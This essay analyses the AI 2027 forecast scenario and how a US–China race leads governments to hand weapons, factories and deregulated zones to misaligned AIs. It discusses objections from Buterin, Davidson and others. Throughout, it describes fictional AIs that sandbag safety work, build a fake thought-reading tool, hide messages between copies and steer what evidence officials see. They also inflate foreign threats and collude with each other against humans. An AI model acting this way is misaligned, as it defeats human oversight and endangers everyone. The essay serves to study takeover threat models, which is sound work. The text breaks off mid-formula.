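# The US–China arms race and the handover of weapons, factories and land to AI in AI 2027

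## AI 2027 and the rivalry as it stands at the end of 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of AI's near future, written as a story. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as their AI systems take over AI research and then outgrow human control. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and humanity dies in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops using that AI and rebuilds its AI so that people can monitor its reasoning, and humans stay in control.

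AI 2027 places the handover between the suspicion of 2027 and the deaths of 2030. During 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, give their AIs weapons, robot factories, and zones exempt from ordinary regulation. A government might have a different reason for granting each. Weapons let an AI kill or threaten people. Factories let it make more robots and weapons, and eventually do without human labour. Exemption from regulation removes the permits and inspections that could have slowed construction or revealed its purpose.

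The summary of AI 2027 leaves open whether the arms race explains the handover, or whether governments and companies would have given up much the same things for profit and convenience. In it, an AI with aims of its own uses the US race with China "as an excuse" for ever wider deployment, but the AI Futures Project adds that persuasion is easy because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". If so, the excuse may have contributed little to the handover.

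### Who wrote the scenario, and what kind of forecast it is

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, after he broke with the company in 2024. He made the AI 2027 forecast with Eli Lifland, a leading forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had run a policy centre in Washington, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student of AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a readable story and said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he deserved no credit for the forecast. It drew attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he had written a similar exercise that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Its errors included predicting a surge of AI propaganda that never came.

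The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments, companies and other players. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branching point, asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They found this harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

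Only the race ending of AI 2027 is a forecast in the ordinary sense. The slowdown ending starts from an outcome chosen in advance and describes what the writers judged the most likely path to it. Differences between the endings are useful evidence of what the writers believe about causes, but they don't test those beliefs.

AI 2027 is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. It expresses hope that the events it depicts will not happen, and it declines to endorse many of the choices in either branch, though it considers slowing down better than racing. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 extend measured trends in computing power and test scores. It acknowledges that later forecasts are less certain, because AI speeds up AI research and changes those trends. By October 2027 it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to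 predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The handover takes place in this last and most speculative part of the scenario.

### The timetable against events

The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of happening, were somewhat later because such forecasts have a long tail of late possibilities. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 as a firm date. Astral Codex Ten had already described the scenario at publication as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

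In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on time. Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the three forecasters' dates only slightly. By then the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

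In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027.

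That claim covers one quantity, whereas the August figure averaged many. Outsiders also cannot check the claim. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but gives the same milestone a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks there than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing. METR used scores from well-specified tests and Naam used records of messy daily work, so both could be right about what they measured.

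For the handover, what the August grading found about China matters more than what it found about speed. In the scenario's chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI companies into one national effort. The AI Futures Project concedes that this does not seem to have happened, though it adds that its members are not China experts. Its guesses about the balance of strength have held up better. Chinese models trail by about seven months, against a predicted six, and the project still considers 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's AI computing power. If the race drives the scenario's events, the lack of a unified Chinese effort is a larger problem for the forecast than lateness, since a late forecast can still be right about how events unfold.

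### The race up to August 2027

In AI 2027, China starts to take the AI race seriously but is short of chips. In February 2027 its spies partly make up for the shortage by stealing the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The spies use insiders' credentials to copy the weights in under two hours, taking about 4% from each of some 25 servers. The American President retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

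The theft gives DeepCent a capable automated researcher but no additional chips to run it on. AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI computing power in August at 10%, compared with 70% for American companies, including 20% for OpenBrain alone. DeepCent's AIs make its research on algorithms ten times faster, while OpenBrain's make its own 25 times faster. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and the gap looks more likely to widen than to close.

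The whole argument for racing will rest on OpenBrain's two-month lead. In August, DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, when OpenBrain reached a tenfold multiplier on algorithmic research. During those two months, OpenBrain did between 10 and 25 months of ordinary research every month, so its lead is between 20 and 50 months of work at the old pace. DeepCent is also moving at about half OpenBrain's speed. If that ratio held, it would need closer to four months than two to do the same research. By the scenario's own figures, then, a short pause would have reduced OpenBrain's lead but probably not eliminated it.

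In AI 2027, officials in Washington believe they must keep building or lose catastrophically to China. They draw up plans to seize other American companies' datacentres for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of computing power from 20% to 50%, and they ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese datacentres. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, where one manufacturer makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Because China is behind, it has the stronger interest in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

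A smaller group of American officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. They worry most that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy. In a footnote, AI 2027 compares this to Cortés, who fled Tenochtitlán and came back to destroy it with an army drawn mostly from rival native cities. Washington therefore foresees that an AI might exploit the rivalry, but expects it to do so by changing sides, and prepares emergency shutdowns for the datacentres. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI does not need to change sides, because its own government will give it what it wants.

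### Why Agent-4 would want power

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is not yet a superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the race ending, its successor reaches that level in December.

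Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This happens because OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, an answer that merely looks honest gets the same score as an honest one. The previous model, Agent-3, was also misaligned, in that it flattered its overseers and hid its failures, but it did not plot against them. Agent-4 recognises that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to advance them. For readers who doubt that words such as "wants" and "schemes" apply to machines, AI 2027 suggests substituting "behaves as if", which does not change the argument.

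The usual argument that an AI with odd goals would be dangerous, rather than merely useless, starts with a system that has a large goal, one it can always achieve more of, such as making scientific discoveries. It will make more discoveries with more computers, energy and money, and fewer if somebody switches it off or retrains it to do something else. A plan that secures resources and prevents interference will therefore tend to work better than one that doesn't, whether the goal is discoveries, profits or prime numbers. The AI needs no malice or fear of death to follow such a plan. People in the field call this instrumental convergence, because the same means serve very different goals.

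The argument does not apply equally to every AI. An AI asked to sort one spreadsheet gains nothing from a second datacentre, and an AI that gives real weight to human consent has a reason to stop and ask. The argument also establishes only a motive, and whether a system acts on it depends on its chances of success. Agent-4 makes no attempt to break out of its datacentre because it can expect to gain more by staying useful and being trusted to design its successor.

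Training on long, difficult tasks may also reward gathering resources and influence so regularly that these become aims in themselves. AI 2027 distinguishes a single copy, which does not mind being shut down because that happens all day long, from the collective of copies, which tries to preserve itself and expand as human organisations do. The scenario presents all this as a best guess and says that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have. Agent-5, the successor, is a simpler case. Agent-4 builds it around one aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats, so its pursuit of weapons and factories follows directly from that aim. The doubtful step is the earlier claim that Agent-4 itself would seek power.

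### The vote and the refused pause

OpenBrain finds signs, but not proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving it. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its results on some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show that it keeps thinking about deception and takeover when its work doesn't involve either. Each sign has an innocent explanation, but together they alarm the safety researchers, who circulate a memo explaining their concerns and urge the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. By this time OpenBrain has already handed its cybersecurity over to Agent-4, partly because of the danger of Chinese infiltration.

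In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and European leaders demand a pause, as do India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House sets up a committee of company leaders and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then applies some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem.

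This vote may reflect fear of China, the officials' attachment to power, or both. AI 2027 lists among its lessons that an international race leads to cutting corners on safety, but its summary also mentions that the company and defence officials who decide stand to lose a great deal of power if the research slows. Either motive would lead them to vote the same way, so the vote cannot show which of them mattered.

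By November, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and his safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues.

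In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps racing in October because its lead over China is too small to let it stop. By November its lead is large, and it sees no need to stop. If fear of losing were its only reason for racing, China's offer to stop as well should at least have led to negotiations. The refusal could be defended on security grounds, since a pause is worth little if the other side can cheat, and American diplomats had wondered in August how anyone would monitor such an agreement. But OpenBrain's leaders don't mention cheating. They talk as if they expect to win, which suggests that the prospect of victory also motivates them. The refusal may not reflect their motives alone, though, because Agent-5 is already arranging what evidence the committee sees and holding out the prospect of a decisive victory over China.

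By December 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, the cabinet and the military can consult Agent-5 directly, and the rest of the race ending assumes that it has influence over them. OpenBrain has let it help with defence research and cyberattacks. The new arsenals, robot factories and exempted zones come later, but AI 2027 says December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

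## How Agent-5 obtains weapons, factories and exempted zones

Humans have probably lost control by the end of 2027, and nobody in power is likely to decide to stop Agent-5. But Agent-5 still needs more from them, because they could stop it if they tried. The AI Futures Project concludes that Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup in December 2027, but that humans would still be likely to "pull the plug". In a note, the forecasters add that humans are ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so a failed coup might stop Agent-5 for good. Agent-5 loses very little by waiting in comparison, because an AI that hopes to spread through space gives up only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach if it starts a few years late.

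Agent-5 also depends on people to keep it running. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that a misaligned AI would not want a war with humans while it needed them to maintain its computers. To test whether it still needs them, he imagines that everyone dropped dead and asks whether the factories and robots would carry on. Scott Alexander similarly writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that an unaligned superintelligence wants its own industrial base so that it can kill all humans "without the lights going out".

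Agent-5 therefore needs both weapons and robots. It needs weapons to defend its factories from bombing, and robots to maintain its electricity supply, which it could otherwise lose even after winning a war. Exemption from regulation lets it get both sooner.

### The claim about Chinese weapons

By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Much of their evidence that it is safe comes from Agent-5 itself. According to the notes by the AI Futures Project, it has built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The evidence also includes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for some use, which shows that Agent-5 would always refuse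 malicious requests. This is true according to the notes, but it only addresses misuse by bad actors, and the danger in the story comes from Agent-5's own aims.

Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons. It describes drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The first strike is probably the most alarming, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting the other to be able to retaliate. If AI helped China find and destroy America's missiles and submarines at the outset, that expectation would disappear.

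As a remedy, Agent-5 offers weapons that can resist whatever China can produce "within a few months". This may mean that the American weapons will be ready in a few months, or that they will match anything China can build in that time. Either way, the generals have months to act, too little time for a long trial of the new systems or for a treaty.

They speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry despite their misgivings. Their main concern is taking humans out of the loop, which means letting machines act without a person approving each step. The scenario doesn't specify which decisions the machines now make alone, or whether these include any use of nuclear weapons. It also includes no vote in Congress or order from the President, so it is unclear how much of the government agreed. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument to their own side.

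AI 2027 does not establish whether Agent-5's claim was true when Agent-5 made it. The word "convince" fits both a sound warning and a lie. China has a mildly superhuman AI by early 2028 and good reason to fear an American attack, which makes the claim more plausible. But China has far fewer chips than the US, and Agent-5 deceives its overseers whenever it judges that it can do so safely. The Chinese AI would have little reason to expose a lie, since the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Both countries do have large arsenals of new weapons by 2029, which gives the claim some support but does not prove that it was true in mid-2028. By 2029 each country has been arming for months on its own AI's advice, so warnings that were false when given could have led both countries to build the weapons.

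If Agent-5's warning about Chinese weapons is true, it hardly needs to deceive anyone. An honest adviser would have given the same warning, and Agent-5 would deceive officials only by leaving out that an AI with its own aims will control the American defences. If the warning is false, Agent-5 relies on officials who already expect the worst of China. Governments have believed inflated estimates of a rival's arsenal without any help from AI. Either way, the rivalry makes the warning believable. Without a hostile great power, Agent-5 would need to give generals some other reason to give up control of weapons, and it is hard to think of an equally persuasive one.

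### Weapons, intelligence and command

In a note on Agent-5's promise, the AI Futures Project lists five things the military might receive, and calls the list very incomplete. Two are weapons. One is a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. The other is a small kamikaze drone that needs no radio signal, unlike today's first-person-view drones, which rely on a link to a pilot that an enemy can jam. A few spies could smuggle in large numbers of the new drones and launch swarms at datacentres and military bases from a few kilometres away.

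These are odd weapons for "resisting" an attack, because the undersea drones would take away China's ability to retaliate. Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, and a country relies on them to strike back if it loses everything else. Agent-5 has just attributed much the same threat to China. Even if American generals wanted the drones only as a precaution, Chinese generals could not safely assume so. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure, so the other arms in turn. After the first round, an AI that wanted both countries to keep arming could point mostly to real threats.

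The other three items are jobs for Agent-5 itself. In military intelligence, it would process the data that close to a million people in the American intelligence services now handle, with more attention to each piece and far faster and more cheaply. In command and control, it would plan and direct operations, because it is by far the best US strategist in every wargame and simulation. In espionage and counterespionage, it would hack, recruit sources, surveil and interrogate.

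Intelligence and counterespionage jobs may be more useful than the drones to an AI seeking power. A general who doubted the reports from China would ordinarily turn to the intelligence services, but in 2028 he would be asking Agent-5 to check its own reports. Counterespionage would also put Agent-5 in charge of looking for traitors. Keeping classified work on separate computers would not help much. Some copies of Agent-5 already run on extra-secure machines and are specially trained to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass crucial information to the other copies.

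The wargames have a related weakness, because they measure whether Agent-5 can beat an opponent, and a disloyal strategist could score as highly as a loyal one. Better results strengthen the case for giving Agent-5 command, but they don't show what it would do with that command. The generals' mistake is understandable, since they choose the adviser with the best record on everything they can test.

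### Who builds the factories, and who pays

To speed up their military build-up, the United States and China set up networks of special economic zones for new factories and laboratories. As central planner in these zones, AI decides what the factories make and where materials and workers go, and the government waives red tape. The scenario does not list the waived rules, which might cover anything from building permits to environmental and workplace safety law.

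Alexander told Patel that the AIs themselves ask for the exempted zones, perhaps in deserts or other places where few people live, and that workers arrive by bus. On his blog, he writes that the AIs would probably begin in existing car factories, staffed by people in an ordinary city, though a small zone might cover a few blocks of Detroit. Once they outgrew these factories, they would need empty land where they could build without the usual human regulations.

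At first people do the physical work. Many of them lost their previous jobs to Agent-5, and very high salaries and shares in the new ventures draw them to the zones. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of factory construction using augmented-reality glasses or smartphones. They need this guidance because its designs are generations ahead of existing ones. For the same reason, very few of the many people who see inside a zone understand what they are building.

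In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. But he questions its emphasis on humanoid robots, because billions of people already have that shape and can follow instructions. He still expects the superintelligence to work towards a fully automated economy, but he thinks robots of other shapes are more likely to dominate. By the same reasoning, if people with smartphones can do most of the work, robots add less to a quick arms build-up than the scenario implies. However, Agent-5 still needs robots for when it can no longer count on people.

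Wall Street provides the money, investing trillions of dollars, whereas a government would normally fund an emergency arms programme through taxes and borrowing. Private investors expect a return, which stored missiles do not earn, so they are presumably investing in everything the factories will later produce. The workers also hold shares, so a growing number of people would lose money if the government closed a zone.

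By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month. The scenario does not divide that figure between the two countries. Alexander estimated from memory that this was about four times Tesla's car output. He also wrote that he was sceptical of such fast automation but had only vague, general objections to the other forecasters' research.

Patel was even more doubtful. Kokotajlo asked him to assume an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and a President eager to use them against China, and to guess when the robot economy could carry on without humans. Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but suggested about 2040. Kokotajlo summed up the disagreement as ten years versus one year. He regards the time to a self-sufficient robot economy as the estimate that matters, and said the story does not depend on its more exotic later technologies, such as microscopic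 robots.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to keep officials' trust for roughly two years after its deception begins. If Patel is right about a ten-year wait, Agent-5 would have to keep that trust through several elections and changes of military command, while depending on human electricians and miners throughout. People would also have more chances to notice where the factories' output was going.

### Factories that build factories

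The AI Futures Project writes that most of the new manufacturing capacity goes to building still more manufacturing capacity, and the rest goes to consumer goods and weapons. Weapons therefore take less than half of what the zones produce, and probably much less, even though the stated purpose of the zones is to speed up the military build-up.

That is not necessarily a contradiction, because a country preparing for a distant war may get more weapons by building factories first. Suppose that factories can double their capacity in a year if they build only more factories, and that they can switch entirely to weapons at any moment. If war is three years away, making weapons from the start yields 36 months' worth of the original output. Expanding for the first 18 months multiplies capacity by about 2.8, so the remaining 18 months yield about 51 months' worth.

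If war is six months away, making weapons immediately yields six months' worth. Expanding for three months and then making weapons yields only about 3.6 months' worth, because the factories have had too little time to grow. In this simple model, expanding first produces more weapons only if the war is more than about 17 months away. The zones may grow faster than in this model, because they can buy supplies from the ordinary economy. If they double every six months, the threshold falls to about nine months.

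Agent-5 describes a threat that is a few months away when it asks the generals to take humans out of the loop. Putting most capacity into further expansion is the wrong plan for a threat that close. It makes sense for a rivalry that lasts for years, in which the country with the larger industry eventually has the larger arsenal. An honest planner might reasonably prepare for both by making a first batch of weapons quickly and putting the remaining capacity into expansion. But the near threat might justify an emergency delivery of drones without justifying the handover of a permanent and growing industrial base to an AI, so the generals would need a separate argument for that decision.

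The split suits Agent-5 well, because extra factories bring it closer to doing without people, and extra weapons would be of limited use while it still needed people to run the power stations. But the split would not have exposed Agent-5 as disloyal, since a loyal AI preparing for a long contest might have chosen much the same one. AI 2027 does not say whether officials know how the output is divided, or whether anyone asks for more weapons and fewer factories, though an official who took the emergency seriously would have had good reason to ask.

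### How much of this needs a race

According to Astral Codex Ten, the race in AI 2027 motivates both countries to neglect safety and pursue full automation over public objections, so that AI runs most of the economy by about 2029. Alexander gave the reasoning in his later list of takeaways, where he imagines the superintelligences in their datacentres asking for money, factories and government support, and explains separately why they would get each.

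He uses rivalry with China to explain only the government support, not the money or the factories. Investors, he thinks, would obviously accept a stake in a superintelligence. He pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so a company in its position could buy factories. On government support, he argues that delaying for more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide" if China is also close to superintelligence and full automation makes an economy grow by 50% a year, compared with 25% for half-hearted automation.

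At those growth rates, a country that hesitates while an equal rival does not will have an economy about a sixth smaller than the rival's after one year, and less than half its size after four. This is a serious reason not to hesitate for long, but it leaves room for a delay of several months. It also concerns the size of economies, not secret weapons, so it supports the factories and the waiver of regulations much better than it supports taking humans out of the loop. A country could automate its car plants at full speed and still require an officer's approval before a drone attacks.

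Alexander's second reason why governments would agree does not depend on China. He argues that persuasion and politics are skills AIs can learn, so superintelligences that are better than people at every such skill should generally get what they want. If this is right, the race may only make the handover happen sooner. He made a similar point to Patel, saying that without an arms race the "geniuses" would be more likely to sit in their datacentre until somebody agreed to let them out, whereas a race gets them out "sooner rather than later" because governments fear competitors and the AIs themselves ask to be released.

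The AI Futures Project claims that the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, although it is far better. Agent-5 has a plausible case for being trusted, many important people already believe it, and they have other things to worry about, including China, voters, jobs and the opposition party. An ordinary lobbyist succeeds mostly by asking for things that powerful people already have some reason to grant. The less persuasive Agent-5 is, the more the handover depends on motives officials already had. On the military side, the strongest of these is fear of China.

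Officials in Washington also compete with one another. Those who refuse to use Agent-5 fall behind colleagues who use it, and get a reputation as Luddites or dinosaurs. This pressure would exist even without China, and it gives each official a personal reason to trust Agent-5 with more work.

AI 2027 also describes few public objections in 2028, though the race is supposed to override them. The major backlash comes in October 2027, after the leaked memo. By mid-2028 people are losing their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the change so skilfully, and the government pays so generously, that they are happy to be replaced. AI safety researchers are mocked because the disasters they predicted have not happened. The race may have helped the project survive public anger in 2027, but prosperity seems to be the main reason people are content in 2028.

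### Objections to this step

Most published criticism of AI 2027 concerns how fast AI will improve, and comparatively little of it examines how Agent-5 gets its weapons and factories. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes closest to doing so in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025). He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. His arguments mainly concern the killing of humanity in 2030, but several also apply to the decisions of 2028.

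Vitalik expects AI to force governments to rebuild their systems for physical security, including police forces, which today answer to a strong national command in some places and are local in others. Governments could get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and police forces. Or they could combine locally developed tools with open-source technology, which anyone can inspect. In the race ending, the American military takes the first option and gives Agent-5 a role in intelligence, strategy and weapons all at once.

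Vitalik also prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". The first kind includes air filters that remove germs and software with fewer security flaws. The second requires a central power that watches everyone and strikes at threats, and he warns that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. Most of what the military might receive from Agent-5 is of the second kind. Drones that can trail Chinese submarines could presumably trail American ones too, whereas an air filter would be of little use to an AI that wanted to harm people.

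To counter a superintelligent persuader, Vitalik proposes giving decision-makers such as politicians and civil servants a slightly less intelligent AI of their own to check its claims. The American generals could have a second AI check the warning about China against the satellite pictures and intercepted messages. Vitalik adds that integrating AI closely with the military would make many methods of keeping it aligned less likely to work, and that a determination to beat China therefore adds to the danger.

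Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the second AI would not exist, because nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or a small company might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain and Agent-5 might sabotage them with regulation and distractions. Agent-5 could also have removed its rivals by merging with them or by selling better products. Kokotajlo agreed that armour is preferable where possible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

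Abram Demski, a researcher on AI alignment, argued in the same discussion that new defensive technology would come from AI, and in this story all the best AIs are on the same side. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, suggested that human experts could try to catch this by listing the 50 most promising defences themselves and comparing their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, its developers would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it to stop.

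Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. The AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and observers would disagree about whether the gaps meant anything. He compared this with OpenAI, which has not put serious effort into reforms that would prevent a few people from gaining enormous power. Many people might want such reforms, he argued, but they have not concluded from their absence that the company is malicious. He conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China.

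Patel also argued that copies of Agent-5 working all over the economy would have to keep up the same deception, and that sooner or later one that had lost contact with the others would make up a story and get caught. Kokotajlo expects such slips, and noted that in the scenario they happen in 2027 without stopping OpenBrain. Later slips would come when AI had spread halfway through the economy and everyone was frightened by news of Chinese killer drones. Alexander thought people would dismiss each one as an ordinary side effect of training, as they already do when an AI lies. On their account, fear of China helps Agent-5 obtain weapons and protects it from the consequences of its mistakes.

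Davidson's other objection is harder to answer because it depends on how long factories take to build. Kokotajlo had argued that a trustworthy AI six months behind Agent-5 would probably lose to it. Davidson replied that an AI takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes several years to build, so a six-month delay seemed fine. He also saw this as a reason not to concentrate AI development in a single project. If Patel's guess of 2040 is roughly right, a trustworthy rival would have even longer to catch up. Kokotajlo's best response is that such a rival is unlikely to exist. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he thinks that making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months, and that racing companies are unlikely to accept the delay.

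This is a good reply to any plan that relies on a friendly superintelligence, but a weaker one to precautions that don't require one. The military could have kept human analysts assessing Chinese weapons, refused to let one system both report the threat and command the response, and sent inspectors into the zones to count the factories making arms. Agent-5 might have outwitted the people responsible, but it would have had to take more risks. Each precaution would have slowed the build-up, perhaps by months, when Agent-5 had told the generals that was all the time they had.

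## The pact between the American and Chinese AIs and the treaty of 2029

In the AI Futures Project's story, the American and Chinese AIs have already made a pact by the time the American generals set aside their misgivings in mid-2028. DeepCent-2, the most advanced Chinese system, is only mildly superhuman early that year, but it understands the American AI, Agent-5, better than any person does, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Although their goals differ somewhat, the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans, and each then urges its own government to arm.

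AI 2027 does not explain how the two AIs make contact or what each promises. Contact is probably easier to explain, because OpenBrain has already let Agent-5 help with cyberattacks on China, which gives Agent-5 an official reason to be inside Chinese networks. It is harder to see why either AI would believe the other's promises, since both are deceiving the people who built them.

### Rival governments, allied advisers

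Suppose America builds a thousand drones and China responds with a thousand of its own. Neither country has gained on the other, and both have paid for the drones. But if AIs run both forces, the two AIs together command two thousand more drones than before, and humans are weaker in comparison. Each government still loses when its rival arms, whereas the AIs gain from both build-ups.

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have different goals, so each may also want an arsenal of its own in case the other breaks the agreement. That would make the build-up partly a real arms race between the AIs, even while they cooperate against humans. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this possibility.

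In August 2027, American officials had worried about a different alliance, in which a rogue AI would escape and join a foreign enemy, as Cortés had joined Tlaxcala and other rivals of Tenochtitlán. According to a note by the AI Futures Project, the officials weren't especially concerned about what such an AI could do on its own.

Agent-5 stays in its datacentres, works for the American military, and allies itself with China's AI rather than with China. Because it never breaks out, an emergency shutdown designed for a breakout would not have been triggered. China's leaders gain no rogue ally and are deceived as badly as America's. For the analogy with the Spanish conquest of Mexico to fit, Tenochtitlán and Tlaxcala would each have needed a Spanish adviser recommending preparations for war against the other city, with the two advisers secretly working together.

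### Consensus-1

By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers unnoticed, and bird-sized drones that hunt the smaller ones. They also have new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Many of these weapons are meant to defeat one another, which may be why the build-up seems self-sustaining to other countries.

After a long debate in which AIs assist both sides, the two governments agree to stop the build-up and use AI peacefully for the benefit of all humanity. The AIs propose the central provision, that each country replace its AI with a single successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs will design it together, and it will supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces Agent-5 on all its chips, and China does something similar.

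The treaty is a real compromise, but the AIs made it for their own benefit, to avoid fighting each other. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both. Agent-5's purpose was to make the world safe for Agent-4, so Consensus-1 ultimately serves Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts. No rival AI remains to oppose it.

To the diplomats, Consensus-1 must seem to solve the problem of how to monitor and enforce an agreement on AI, which had troubled them since August 2027. Inspectors can now check which model is running on which chips, but they can't check its goals, because humans in this ending never learn how to do that. Joint design doesn't protect either country, because the two AIs designing the model are secretly allies, which neither government knows. Hostile designers would each have searched the other's work for tricks.

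### Whether the AIs could keep a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational states fight. War harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. He gave two main reasons why states might fail to reach one. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer a deal to war, but one state would later have reason to break the deal and nobody could stop it.

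Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. They cannot rely on a promise to leave each other alone, and long acquaintance doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal won't be alive to punish it. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are in much the same position. DeepCent-2 understands Agent-5 well, but in Fearon's account commitment problems arise even between parties that know each other's motives perfectly.

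The difference in strength between the AIs makes matters worse. Fearon describes a rising state that has a probability p₁ of winning a war now and a higher probability p₂ later. The declining state does better to attack at once, even if its rival concedes everything for the time being, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

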